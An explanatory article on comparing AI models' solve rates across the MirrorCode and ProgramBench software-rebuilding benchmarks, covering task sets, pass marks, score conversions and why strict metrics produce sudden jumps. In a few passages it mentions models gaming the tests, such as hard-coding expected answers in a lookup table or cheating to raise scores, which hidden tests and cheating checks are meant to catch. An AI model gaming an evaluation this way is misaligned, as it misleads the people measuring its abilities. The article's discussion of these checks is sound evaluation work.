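# Comparing solve rates on software-rebuilding benchmarks across model generations

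## What software-rebuilding benchmarks measure

A software-rebuilding benchmark tests whether an AI model can write a new program that behaves like an existing one without seeing the original's source code. The model can run the existing program, called the target program, as often as it likes and can read its manual. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how large a program a model can build without human help. Two appeared in 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built MirrorCode with METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard built ProgramBench.

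Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced MirrorCode on 26 June, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in the lead at a solve rate of 56%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's developers on earlier models: "Leading models from a year ago would have scored about 30%". The developers add that those models could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. At face value, the solve rate nearly doubled in a year, a gain of about 26 percentage points.

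"Would have scored" could mean that Epoch AI ran older models on the finished benchmark or that it estimated their scores. It presumably ran at least GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, since The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* compares the costs of these older models with those of their successors on the same tasks. "Leading" is also vague. The Decoder gives 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the newer models' scores span 24 points, nearly as much as the year's claimed gain. If the 30% is an average over several older models, it should be compared with the average of the three newer ones, which is 44%, and the gain shrinks from 26 points to 14.

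The 26 points are a measured gain in ability only if the comparison is like-for-like, meaning that the old and new models were run under the same configuration. A configuration is the exact set of target programs, programming languages, time and money limits, and scoring rules behind a published score. The tests also have to reject wrong programs and accept right ones. Following a single task from start to finish makes it easier to see how these conditions could fail.

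### One task from start to finish

One of MirrorCode's target programs, gotree, is a command-line toolkit for reading and manipulating phylogenetic trees, the branching diagrams biologists use to show lines of descent. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands, according to Epoch AI's overview page, *MirrorCode*. A task is one target program plus the conditions for rebuilding it, such as the programming language, so rebuilding gotree in Go and rebuilding it in Ada are two tasks. A run is one attempt by one model at one task.

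The model starts in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet connection. It has a compiled copy of gotree, which it can run but cannot read, along with the documentation and a set of example test inputs. Because gotree is open-source, a model with internet access could download the source code.

A language model by itself only produces text, so it works through a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, edit files and continue over many steps. MirrorCode's scaffold is simple, according to Epoch AI. The model reasons, takes an action, reads the result and repeats, a pattern known as ReAct. The model has a command line, a text editor, and tools for running the example tests and submitting the finished work.

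The model then works mostly by trial and error. It runs gotree with some arguments, reads the output, writes code meant to print the same thing, and compares the two. Where the manual is vague, for example about the order of results, the model can try an input on the original program. A long run soon exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The scaffold then condenses the earlier part of the session, a step called compaction, and the model continues from the shortened record.

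When the model submits its code, the scoring system copies it into a second sandbox without the original gotree, so a submission that passes every command on to the original will fail. The system then runs the rebuilt program on the tests and compares its normal output (stdout) and error messages (stderr) with the original's, character for character, so a stray space is enough to fail a test.

Some of these are hidden tests, which the model never sees while it works. Without them, a model could get a perfect score by writing a program that looks up the expected answers in a table instead of computing them. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests across the benchmark.

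Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours on gotree, at a cost of $251, and the best rebuilds by any model failed only one test. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks for the same job. That range deserves some caution, because MirrorCode's developer Tom Adamczewski said in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, recorded before the release, that the human times then attached to its tasks were guesses with no data behind them.

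### MirrorCode

Adamczewski wanted a kind of task whose difficulty he could keep raising without changing the set-up. Command-line programs suit this well because they range from utilities of a few dozen lines to compilers and interpreters with hundreds of thousands. The released benchmark has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, tools for converting and querying data, bioinformatics software, programming-language interpreters, code checkers, and cryptography and compression tools.

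Epoch AI sorts the 25 programs into three size groups, with ten Small and fifteen Medium or Large. The Decoder reports that every model tested reliably rebuilds small programs such as uuid. But line count is only a rough guide to difficulty. Clark lists pkl, a configuration language from Apple, at 61,000 lines of code and qsv_select at 87,000. Yet qsv_select only selects and reorders the columns of a table, and few programmers would expect it to be the harder one to copy.

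Each MirrorCode task specifies the programming language the model must use. The benchmark supports six languages, including Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which has far less public code for models to learn from. With 25 programs, that makes 150 possible tasks. Epoch AI has published 22 of the programs, or 132 tasks, and keeps the other three private. It does not always run every task. The paper and the public leaderboard use different configurations, and Epoch AI warns that their scores are not directly comparable.

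Each target program has hundreds to thousands of tests, drawn from the original program's test suite, real-world data and cases that a language model helped write. The pass mark is 100%, so a rebuilt program must pass every test to count as solved. The model can run the visible tests at any point without ending the session, and each run gives it a list of what is still wrong. Adamczewski attributes the long productive runs partly to this precision, because a model with an exact target can tell roughly how far it has come.

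### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the model no such list. A task starts in much the same way, with a program the model can run but not read, its documentation and no internet access. But the model sees none of the tests, so it has to work out for itself which behaviours to try on the original, and it gets no warning about the ones it missed.

The benchmark is also much larger, with 200 target programs from GitHub, including the video tool FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and 770 tests. Programs range from 212 lines to about 2.7 million. The model may write in any language. Across the nine models in the paper, Python was the most common choice, used in 36% of runs, and the rebuilt program was in the same language as the original exactly half the time.

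Writing tests for 200 programs by hand would be slow, and most of the projects had few tests that exercised the whole program from outside. Yang and colleagues used an AI agent to write the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a small scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. The agent reads the source code, runs the original program with varied inputs and turns what it observes into tests. It measures which lines of the source the tests exercise, then writes more tests to reach the rest. An automatic check flags weak tests, such as those that only check whether the program exited without an error, and the agent revises them. Finally, the researchers discard any test that the original program does not pass every time or that a dummy program can pass.

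One of the resulting tests, for the compression tool zstd, compresses 4,096 random bytes and has the program verify the compressed file, which should succeed. The test then overwrites one byte in the middle of the file and repeats the verification, which should now fail. A model that never tried giving the original program a damaged file might well leave that behaviour out. The agent that wrote the test could read the source code and the model could not, but the model could have observed every tested behaviour by running the right command.

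A single ProgramBench test can be less strict than a MirrorCode test. One test for the database DuckDB loads a two-row table, runs a query and checks that "Bob" appears in the output and "Alice" does not. A rebuild that formatted its results differently from the original would still pass that test, but it would fail in MirrorCode. Some ProgramBench tests check more than MirrorCode tests do, by including exit codes or the files a program leaves behind.

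The two teams also chose their programs on different principles. According to Yang and colleagues, MirrorCode's developers vetted each program in the preliminary version by hand to check whether a human engineer could feasibly rebuild it under similar constraints. Yang and colleagues declined to judge which behaviours were reasonable to require. They treat the original program as the complete specification, including the eighth decimal place of its output if it prints that many.

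Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode but fully reproduced none of ProgramBench's 200 programs. The benchmarks differ in their programs, visible tests and effort per run, so nobody can attribute the gap to any single cause, but it does show that a solve rate means little without its configuration.

Older benchmarks for building software from scratch gave the model more to start from. In Commit0, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the model receives 54 Python libraries with the function and class bodies removed and fills them in. NL2Repo-Bench provides a written description of the expected structure, and the model creates the files and folders to match.

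### What a solve rate counts

The solve rate is the share of tasks or runs that reach the pass mark, and the choice between tasks and runs can change the figure a lot. If a model attempts four tasks three times each, it might rebuild the first program perfectly in all three runs, the second in two, the third in one and the fourth in none. Its solve rate is 50% if each run is counted separately, 75% if a task counts when it is solved at least once, and 25% if a task must be solved every time. Published results also depend on how successes are counted. Clark quotes the developers as finding at least one perfect run, by some model, for 17 of MirrorCode's 25 programs, or 68%, compared with 56% for the best single model.

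A solve rate also depends on the inference budget, which limits the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), steps, time or money a model may use in one run. Epoch AI aimed to set large budgets because it considered a few dollars' worth of computing too little for a serious attempt at work that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days. A model that runs out of budget before finishing scores zero, the same as a model that could not have finished with any budget.

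Both benchmarks score only behaviour, so a rebuilt program can pass every test even if it is slow or too tangled for any engineer to want to maintain. The ProgramBench results suggest that this is a practical concern. Among rebuilds that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median was 1,173 lines of code and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. Yang and colleagues present their benchmark as a test of software design, and the model does have to make every design decision, but a poor design lowers its score only if it leads to wrong output.

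A reader commenting under Epoch AI's newsletter made a related complaint that most MirrorCode programs break down into many small, standard functions and require little architectural design. Epoch AI holds that a model without the source code must devise a structure for the entire program. The flat, compact rebuilds in ProgramBench lend the complaint some support, though that benchmark uses different programs. The solve rate measures fairly directly a model's ability to keep working towards an exactly specified result until every detail matches. Most commissioned software has no finished original to check against, so a gain on these benchmarks may not carry over fully to ordinary programming work.

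Between two published scores, five things can change, and only a change in the first is what a reader hopes to see in a comparison of model generations:

- The model itself.
- The task set. Developers add and drop target programs, and they can require a language in which models do better or worse.
- The pass mark. A rebuild that fails one test in a thousand is a failure at 100% and a success at 95%.
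- The effort allowed, which covers the inference budget and also the scaffold, since a model with better tools gets more done with the same number of tokens.
- The soundness of the tests and runs. A faulty test can fail a correct program, and a model can raise its score by recalling the original code from its training data or by finding a way to cheat.

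## Fixing the set of tasks behind each score

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 44% in the MirrorCode paper's results, as The Decoder reported them, but roughly 10% on Epoch AI's public leaderboard, according to press coverage in August 2026. The leaderboard score is lower because it leaves out the ten Small programs, most of which GPT-5.5 can apparently rebuild, and counts only the fifteen Medium and Large ones, most of which it cannot.

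Comparing the paper's score for an old model with the leaderboard's score for a new one could easily make a large improvement look like a small one, or even a decline. A careful comparison therefore starts by listing the programs and languages behind each score.

### Two configurations with the same name

Epoch AI's full name for the leaderboard configuration is "MirrorCode (ML, +Private, 2L)". ML stands for the Medium and Large size buckets, "+Private" means the set includes the two unpublished programs in those buckets, and 2L means the model has to rebuild each program in two languages, a mainstream one (generally Go) and Ada. Fifteen programs in two languages make 30 tasks, and Epoch AI runs each task three times, so each model's leaderboard score is based on 90 runs.

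The paper's configuration covers more programs and more languages, and its limits on a run are different.

| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | All 25 | The 15 Medium and Large ones |
| Languages | All six for Small and Medium programs | Two per program, generally Go and Ada |
| Token limit per run | 1 billion, except on Large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit per run | None | 7 days |
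| GPT-5.5's score | 44% | Roughly 10%, according to press coverage |

The 19-day run that featured in the June announcement could not happen on the leaderboard, where a run has to end after a week.

Other configurations exist. Epoch AI and METR published preliminary results in April 2026, and Clark notes that the full release added tests. Anyone outside Epoch AI who runs the open-source version has 22 programs, 13 of them Medium or Large. A lab could honestly report a "MirrorCode score" from any of these sets, and a headline is unlikely to include which set was used.

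Settings can differ even within one table. On a leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a set of tests for coding agents, newer models have had up to 500 steps per run since July 2026, instead of the earlier limit of 250.

The set of tasks is easier to hold fixed for ProgramBench. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, runs its own leaderboard on the 200 public tasks with mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold that Yang and colleagues used. None of the nine models in the original paper fully solved a task, but at least one model on the Vals AI leaderboard has fully solved some. If Vals AI has not changed the tasks, a different mix of programs cannot explain this difference. Newer models probably explain it, though the conditions of the runs still need checking.

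### Working out the score on the larger programs

The best remedy is to find scores for both models under the same configuration. Epoch AI updates its leaderboard regularly, so that is the first place to look. If one score is missing, arithmetic can give a rough substitute.

A score that covers several buckets is a weighted average of the bucket scores. If every program counts equally, each bucket's weight is its share of the programs. With ten Small programs and fifteen larger ones, that gives:

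overall score = (10/25) × score on Small programs + (15/25) × score on larger programs

A model that solves every Small program and nothing else scores 40%, and each program is worth 4 points on the full set. GPT-5.5's 44% is 4 points higher, equivalent to solving one of the fifteen larger programs, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.7's 56% is 16 points higher, equivalent to solving four of the fifteen, or about 27%.

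GPT-5.5's reported leaderboard score provides a check on this method. The paper's figure leads to a prediction of 7%, and the press reported roughly 10%. Removing the Small programs would by itself cut the score by 37 points, so the other changes together seem to have added about 3. The match may be partly luck, because a larger token budget should raise a model's score and Ada may well lower it, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

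The calculation also assumes that the model solves all ten Small programs, which cannot be true of every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 32% in the paper. If programs count equally, solving all the Small ones would alone have given it 40%, so it solved at most 80% of them. The Decoder names two small programs that every model reliably rebuilt, uuid and parseqsv, so presumably some of the other eight are harder.

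For Gemini, the formula gives only a range, because different combinations of solved programs produce the same overall score of 32%. If Gemini solved eight Small programs and no larger ones, it would score zero on the leaderboard's programs. If it solved five Small and three larger programs, it would score 20% on the larger ones.

It is less certain that the paper counts every program equally. The scores of 56%, 44% and 32% are exactly 14, 11 and 8 programs out of 25. Three whole percentages picked at random would all be multiples of four only about once in 64 tries, so this is decent evidence that the paper averages over programs. But if a model solves a program in some languages and not in others, an average over languages should usually leave fractions of a program, so it is a little suspicious that all three scores match whole numbers of programs. Perhaps Epoch AI marked each program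 as either solved or unsolved for the headline figure.

Alternatively, every task may count equally, which would give more weight to programs that the models had to rebuild in more languages. Suppose, for illustration, that MirrorCode had ten Medium and five Large programs, and that the paper used six languages for the Small and Medium programs and two for the Large ones. Then 60 of the 130 tasks would be Small, and the Small bucket's weight would be 46% instead of 40%. Opus 4.7's score on the larger programs would fall from 27% to 18%, and GPT-5.5's 44% would mean that it had failed some of the Small tasks. Anyone publishing converted scores should first check the weighting in the paper. The leaderboard's weighting is clear, because Epoch AI states that it averages each model's solve rate over the 15 programs.

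### Correcting the series 30%, 56%, 64%

The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr gives a leaderboard score of 64% for Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model than Opus 4.7. The two figures from June were about 30% for the leading models of a year earlier and 56% for Opus 4.7. If all three scores covered the same tasks, the gains of about 26 points and then 8 would suggest that progress had slowed sharply.

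But the 64% covers only the fifteen larger programs. If Fable 5 also solved all ten Small programs, its score on the full set would be 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 64%, or about 78%. The other option is to convert Opus 4.7's score to the larger programs, as above.

| Programs covered | Leading models a year earlier | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5 | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as published | About 30% | 56% | 64% | 8 points |
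| All 25 | About 30% | 56% | About 78% | 22 points |
| The 15 larger ones | 0% to 17% | About 27% | 64% | 37 points |

These conversions are arithmetic, and Epoch AI has not published them. Like Gemini, the year-old models get a range because their 30% is below 40%. If they solved only Small programs, which would fit the developers' remark that these models were limited to simpler ones, they score zero on the larger programs. If they solved half of the Small programs, they score about 17%.

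Either correction removes the apparent slowdown. On all 25 programs, the two gains are 26 and 22 points, which is fairly steady. On the larger programs, the last gain is bigger than the previous one, which was between 10 and 27 points.

The size of the last step depends heavily on how many Small programs Opus 4.7 solved:

| Opus 4.7 on Small programs | Implied score on larger programs | Step to Fable 5's 64% |
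|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 37 points |
| 90% | 33% | 31 points |
| 80% | 40% | 24 points |
| 56% | 56% | 8 points |

The published gain of 8 points is right only if Opus 4.7 solves Small programs no more often than larger ones. That is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report that models handle the Small programs reliably and fail on the largest. It is even less plausible given what Yang and colleagues found in ProgramBench. The tasks' order of difficulty was broadly the same for all nine models, which scored higher on simple command-line utilities such as fzf and gron than on complex systems such as FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

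The result can also be tested without assuming how the paper weights programs. Clark quotes a count of 17 programs with at least one perfect run. If those 17 include all ten Small programs, the models in the paper had together solved seven larger ones. Fable 5's score of 64% on the fifteen larger programs is equivalent to 9.6 programs, so it must have had a perfect run on at least ten, including at least three that no model had solved before. If one of the Small programs was among the eight that nobody solved, that minimum drops to two.

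This is a fairly demanding comparison, since it sets one model in two languages against every model in the paper in up to six. The token limit, however, favors Fable 5, which could use ten times as many tokens on Medium programs as the earlier models. Opus 4.7 might have solved some of the same programs with that budget. The corrected steps of 22 and 37 points allow for the missing Small programs but not for the changes in language and budget.

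### Splitting a change into task mix and performance

The 22 and 37 points are the same improvement measured on different sets of programs. Both the mix of programs and the models' performance within the buckets changed between Opus 4.7's 56% and Fable 5's 64%. The measured improvement depends on which change the calculation applies first.

If the mix changes first, dropping the Small programs lowers Opus 4.7's score by 29 points, from 56% to 27%, and the better model then raises it by 37. If performance improves first, the score rises by 22 points, from 56% to 78%, and dropping the Small programs then lowers it by 14. The net gain is 8 points in either order.

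Neither order is more correct than the other, so a common solution is to take the average. For each bucket:

- The task-mix part is the change in the bucket's weight multiplied by the average of its two scores.
- The performance part is the change in the bucket's score multiplied by the average of its two weights.

Demographers use this method to compare death rates between countries, because a country with many old people can have a high death rate even if people of every age are healthier there. Applied to MirrorCode, again on the assumption that both models solve all the Small programs, it gives the following:

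| Bucket | Weight | Score | Task-mix part | Performance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% → 0% | 100% → 100% | −40 | 0 |
| Medium and Large | 60% → 100% | 27% → 64% | +18 | +30 |
| Total | | | −22 | +30 |

Better performance thus added about 30 points and the harder set of programs took away 22, leaving the published gain of 8 points.

The averaged figure helps explain why two headlines differ, but comparing the models on the larger programs alone is a better way to measure progress. That comparison requires an assumption about how Opus 4.7 did on the Small programs but none about Fable 5, whose leaderboard score excludes them. A 37-point difference on fifteen named programs is also easier to interpret than a 30-point difference on a blend of two sets.

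"Performance" here still includes the effect of everything except the mix of sizes. With more detailed results, a reader could group tasks by both size and language, for example Medium programs in Ada, and separate out the change of languages too.

An experiment in ProgramBench suggests that the programming language could affect scores considerably. Yang and colleagues normally let the model choose its language, but in one variant they made it use a different language from the original program's, and expected scores to fall. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did score lower, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models hardly changed. They suspect that models are poor judges of which language suits them. MirrorCode always specifies the language, so the details will differ, but a move from six languages to two could plausibly help one company's models and hurt another's.

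A finer split would also separate the Medium programs from the Large ones, but the published accounts of those results seem to conflict. The Decoder says no model solved any of the Large tasks. Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented pkl, which is almost four times the size of gotree.

Both could be right. Pkl may belong to the Medium bucket, since Clark's quotation does not give its size class, or it may have been only nearly solved. The same passage describes gotree as "successfully reimplemented", although Epoch AI acknowledges that even the best rebuilds of gotree failed one test and so do not strictly count. Besides the 17 programs with a perfect run, the paper lists four with a run above 99%, and pkl might be one of those. The paper's results for individual programs should settle this. Until someone has checked them, a Large score of exactly zero for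 Opus 4.7 is a risky starting point for calculating progress.

### How adding or dropping programs changes the gap

Developers have good reason to remove programs that every leading model solves from a task set, because these programs cost money to run and no longer help to tell those models apart. Removing them lowers every score but widens the gaps between models.

On all 25 programs, Opus 4.7 is 12 points ahead of GPT-5.5. If both models solve all the Small programs, the lead on the fifteen larger ones is 20 points, 27% against 7%. The lead is three programs in both cases, which is 12% of 25 but 20% of 15. The ratio of programs solved changes even more, from about 1.3 on the full set to four on the larger programs, so a company could make its lead look bigger by quoting only the harder set.

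Adding difficult programs can have the opposite effect. If Epoch AI added 15 programs that neither model could solve to the original 25, Opus 4.7's score would fall to 35% and GPT-5.5's to 27.5%. The gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to 7.5, but the ratio of the two scores would stay the same.

If the stronger model can solve some of the new programs, the gap between the two models' scores may widen while the top score hardly moves. Suppose Epoch AI added five programs, and Opus 4.7 solved three of them while GPT-5.5 solved none. Opus 4.7 would then have solved 17 of 30, or 57%, up from 56%. GPT-5.5 would drop from 44% to 37%.

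A new task set can also separate tied models. A model that solves all ten Small programs and one larger program scores 44%, and so does a model that solves eight Small programs and three larger ones. On the leaderboard's programs, they would score 7% and 20%.

A simple precaution is to write the number of programs solved next to each percentage. "Four of the fifteen larger programs" means the same thing whether the benchmark has 15 programs, 25 or 40. Percentages are easier to chart, but they don't show when the total changes.

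### Checking that the percentages are possible

Counting programs also helps catch errors, because only certain percentages are possible with a given number of tasks. With one result for each of ProgramBench's 200 tasks, every task is worth half a percentage point.

Yang and colleagues call a task "almost" resolved if the rebuilt program passes at least 95% of the tests. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 almost resolved 3.0% of the 200 tasks, or six, and Opus 4.6 almost resolved 2.5%, or five. Their figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.6%, can't be right because it would be 3.2 tasks, and the count must be a whole number. ProgramBench's website gave 1.0% for Sonnet 4.6, which is two tasks.

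Some of Sonnet 4.6's results may have been missing when the researchers calculated the figure. Three tasks out of 182 to 193 would round to 1.6%, as would two out of 122 to 129. Sonnet 4.6 had by far the most expensive runs in the paper, averaging $27.09 per task against $3.81 for Opus 4.7, so some could plausibly have been unfinished. The figure could equally be a typing error. Either way, the change from 1.6% to 1.0% is not reliable evidence of a real fall of more than a third, because the difference may be a single task or none.

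Claude Fable 5's leaderboard score has a similar problem. 36Kr reports 64% overall, 64% in Go and 61% in Ada. If half the tasks were in each language, the overall score would be the average of the two, 62.5%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because even 64.4% and 61.4% average only 62.9%.

The reason may be that two of the fifteen programs do not use the usual pair of Go and Ada, as Epoch AI notes in a footnote. If those two replace Go with another mainstream language and keep Ada, there are 13 tasks in Go, 15 in Ada and two in neither. Fable 5 would then need to solve about 87% of the runs in those last two tasks to score 64% overall, which is quite possible.

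Even so, an Ada score of 61% is impossible if all 15 Ada tasks were run three times. Solving 27 of the 45 runs would give 60%, and solving 28 would give 62%. Some runs may be missing, the leaderboard may have more exceptions than the footnote suggests, or 36Kr may have got a number wrong. The split between Go and Ada is worth confirming with Epoch AI before relying on it. The discrepancy matters little for the overall comparison. If Fable 5's true score were 62.5%, its lead over Opus 4.7 on the larger programs would be 36 points instead of 37.

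## Deciding what counts as solved

Two models' scores on the same tasks should not be compared if they count different things as success. On ProgramBench's leaderboard of 11 May 2026, Yang and colleagues report that, for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, 0.5% of programs passed every test and 13.5% passed at least 95% of them.

### Three ways to score the same runs

The blog post *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026) reports four runs of one model on a single task, in which the rebuilt programs passed 81%, 99%, 99% and 99% of the tests. None of the runs counts as a success if the pass mark is 100%, but three do if it is 95%. The average share of tests passed, which does not depend on a pass mark, is 94.5%.

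The order of the calculation matters too. Averaging the four runs before applying the 95% mark would give the model a failing score of 94.5%, even though three of the runs cleared the mark easily.

Yang and colleagues chose the strictest of the three as ProgramBench's primary metric. They call a task "resolved" if the rebuilt program passes every test and their checks do not flag the run as cheating. The leaderboard ranks models by the share of tasks resolved and uses the other two metrics only to break ties. They chose this metric because they wanted to learn whether models can build whole programs, which it measures most directly.

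They consider the average share of tests passed "extremely misleading" as a headline figure, because every task includes very simple tests, such as whether an option exists or what the program prints when asked for help. A rebuild can pass these without doing any of the original's real work. Easy tests also shrink the differences between models' averages. If any model can pass 60% of the tests, a new model that raises the pass rate on the other 40% from 25% to 75% raises the average only from 70% to 90%.

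The 95% mark has a different weakness in that it allows more failures in larger test suites. ProgramBench's smallest suite has 224 tests and its largest has 14,645, so a rebuild could fail 11 tests in the first or 732 in the second and still count as "almost resolved". Even a 99% mark would allow 146 failures in the largest suite, and Yang and colleagues point out that a single failure can indicate a serious fault.

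Yang and colleagues accept the average share of tests passed for relative comparisons between models. This matters here because the purpose of setting scores from different generations side by side is to compare models. A higher average is reasonable evidence that the newer model is better, but poor evidence of how much of the program works, which they say the average does not reliably track.

Another option is to weight the tests. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a forum post critical of the benchmark, suggests 100 points for a very important test and 1 for a test of a little-used, barely documented feature. A crash could then count for more than a misplaced comma, whereas now each counts as one failure. But somebody would have to choose weights for ProgramBench's 248,853 tests, and if the weights later changed, the developers would have to recalculate old scores before comparing them with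 new ones.

### ProgramBench's scores since May 2026

In the original paper of 6 May 2026, none of the nine models fully resolved a single task. About a week later, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task at both its "high" and "xhigh" reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one setting and in Python at the other.

The leaderboard then looked like this, with the percentages converted to tasks out of 200:

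| Model and reasoning setting | Every test passed | At least 95% passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (xhigh) | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 |

The strict solve rate is nearly useless for comparing these models. The top two are tied on it, although one almost resolved 27 tasks and the other 10, and the remaining models are tied with each other. Yang and colleagues recognise this and say they will report the "almost resolved" figure as a supplementary guide until strict scores differ enough to distinguish the models. That figure also needs care, since GPT-5.5 goes from 3 tasks to 27 when only its reasoning setting changes.

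The gap between the two columns had apparently widened considerably by the autumn. An aggregator's copy of the leaderboard dated 22 October 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5 with an "almost resolved" rate of 70.5%, or 141 tasks, while full resolution remains very low. If that is right, the same leaderboard could be used to claim that the best score had risen fivefold since May or that models still could hardly complete any tasks. Both figures are second-hand and need to be confirmed on ProgramBench's own website before they are quoted.

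This caution is justified because aggregators do not always say which metric they are showing. LLM Stats' *Program Bench* gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code a score of 0.536 without explaining what the number measures. It cannot be the share of the 200 tasks solved with one run each, because 53.6% of 200 is 107.2, which is not a whole number. It is most likely the average share of tests passed. A reader who mistook it for a solve rate would think Kimi had solved about a hundred times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 had in May.

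A score may also reflect the work of a model other than the one named beside it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers ran Claude Fable 5 on ProgramBench, its fallback rate was 100%. In a fallback, Anthropic's safeguards pass a prompt to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A ProgramBench score for Fable 5 under those conditions would partly or wholly measure Opus 4.8, so it couldn't serve as the latest point in a comparison across model generations.

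### Why small improvements can produce large jumps

Long test suites make it likely that a model will almost resolve most tasks but fully resolve very few. If a rebuilt program has the same chance p of passing each of the 770 tests in the median ProgramBench task, and the results are independent, then its chance of passing all of them is p^770.

| Chance of passing each test | Average number of failures | Chance of passing all 770 |
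|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.7 | 0.04% |
| 99.8% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99.9% | 0.8 | 46% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 93% |

Between the second and third rows, the model halves its errors and its strict solve rate more than doubles, but the average share of tests passed rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. A model in the first row would almost resolve practically every task while fully resolving none, which roughly matches the October figures. If errors fell steadily over the next few models, the strict score could stay near zero for several releases and then rise sharply.

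Relaxing the pass mark to 95% lowers the range of per-test pass rates over which results rise steeply, but doesn't remove it. On the same assumptions, a program with a 94% chance of passing each test would reach the mark about 12% of the time, and one with a 96% chance would reach it about 92% of the time. So a rise from 13.5% to 70.5% "almost resolved" could also come from a smaller improvement than it seems.

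The strict score also depends heavily on the number of tests. A program with a 99.9% chance of passing each test would have an 80% chance of passing all 224 tests in ProgramBench's smallest suite, but only about a one in 2.3 million chance of passing every test in the largest. Adding tests between two versions of a benchmark therefore makes a high strict score harder to reach, even if the target programs stay the same.

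The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that tests are independent. Tests of the same feature tend to pass or fail together. For example, a rebuild that gets date sorting wrong will fail most of the tests that involve it. Suppose the 770 tests cover 77 features, with ten tests each, and a rebuild gets each feature either completely right or completely wrong. A rebuild that passes 99% of tests on average would then have a 46% chance of passing them all, instead of the 0.04% chance it would have if the tests were independent. At 99.9%, the chance would be 93%. Raising the solve rate from 46% to 93% would therefore take a gain of 0.9 points in the average test pass rate, compared with 0.09 points if the tests were independent.

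Two benchmarks of other kinds of software work show roughly how much failures cluster in practice. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Replit in which models build 17 web products through a series of feature requests. A browser agent then runs 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product, and a product counts as working only if it passes all of its plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans. If failures were independent, a 98% pass rate on 32 plans per product would give fully working products in 52% of builds. The best actual result was 65%.

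The difference is larger in a test by Alibaba researchers and several Asian universities, in which models modify existing applications. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), an Arabic news report on the test, says that GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the acceptance criteria on average and completed 26.4% of the tasks. The 273 tasks had 2,331 criteria, or about 8.5 each. If the criteria were independent, we would expect Astra to complete only about 5% of the tasks.

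Some of this excess probably comes from differences between tasks, since a model can meet every criterion on the easy ones and few on the hard ones. Either way, the simple formula underestimates strict scores. It helps explain why a strict score might jump but is much less useful for predicting when it will.

The Alibaba results also show that a stricter measure can widen the relative gap between two models. Claude Opus 5 met 66.1% of the criteria and completed 18.3% of the tasks. Astra's relative lead is 6% on criteria met and 44% on tasks completed.

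### The older argument about sudden abilities

AI researchers have argued over a more general version of this problem. Some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, had seemed to appear suddenly once language models reached a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric was often responsible. If every digit has to be right, a model scores close to zero until it is very accurate, whereas a metric that gives partial credit shows steady improvement.

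Jason Wei, who had helped popularize the idea of emergent abilities, replied that an almost correct sum is still wrong, and that people care about the correct answer. In 2024, Du and colleagues reported that some abilities still appeared abruptly under smoother metrics, once a model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. So although the choice of metric can create a jump, some jumps may have other causes.

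A sceptical commenter under *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that anyone can make a benchmark's curve steeper by bundling questions together and failing a model that gets any of them wrong. The commenter would prefer to see the full distribution of tests passed. The complaint is fair about the number of tests, which is somewhat arbitrary, since the AI agent that wrote ProgramBench's suites could have stopped at 400 tests for a program or gone on to 1,500. It is less fair about bundling, because people use a program's features together. A database that loses data when it restarts is not 99% useful, even if it handles every query correctly.

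ViBench shows how the same progress looks when measured by whole products and by individual test plans. Across three releases of one model family, the share of first attempts that produced a fully working product rose from 3% to 53% on the benchmark's eight public products. If the 32 test plans per product were independent, the pass rate for individual plans would have risen from about 90% to 98%. The 50-point and 8-point gains would both be accurate, but perhaps the most informative description is that the failure rate on individual plans fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Since failures do cluster, the initial pass rate for individual plans was probably below 90%, so the underlying improvement would be somewhat larger.

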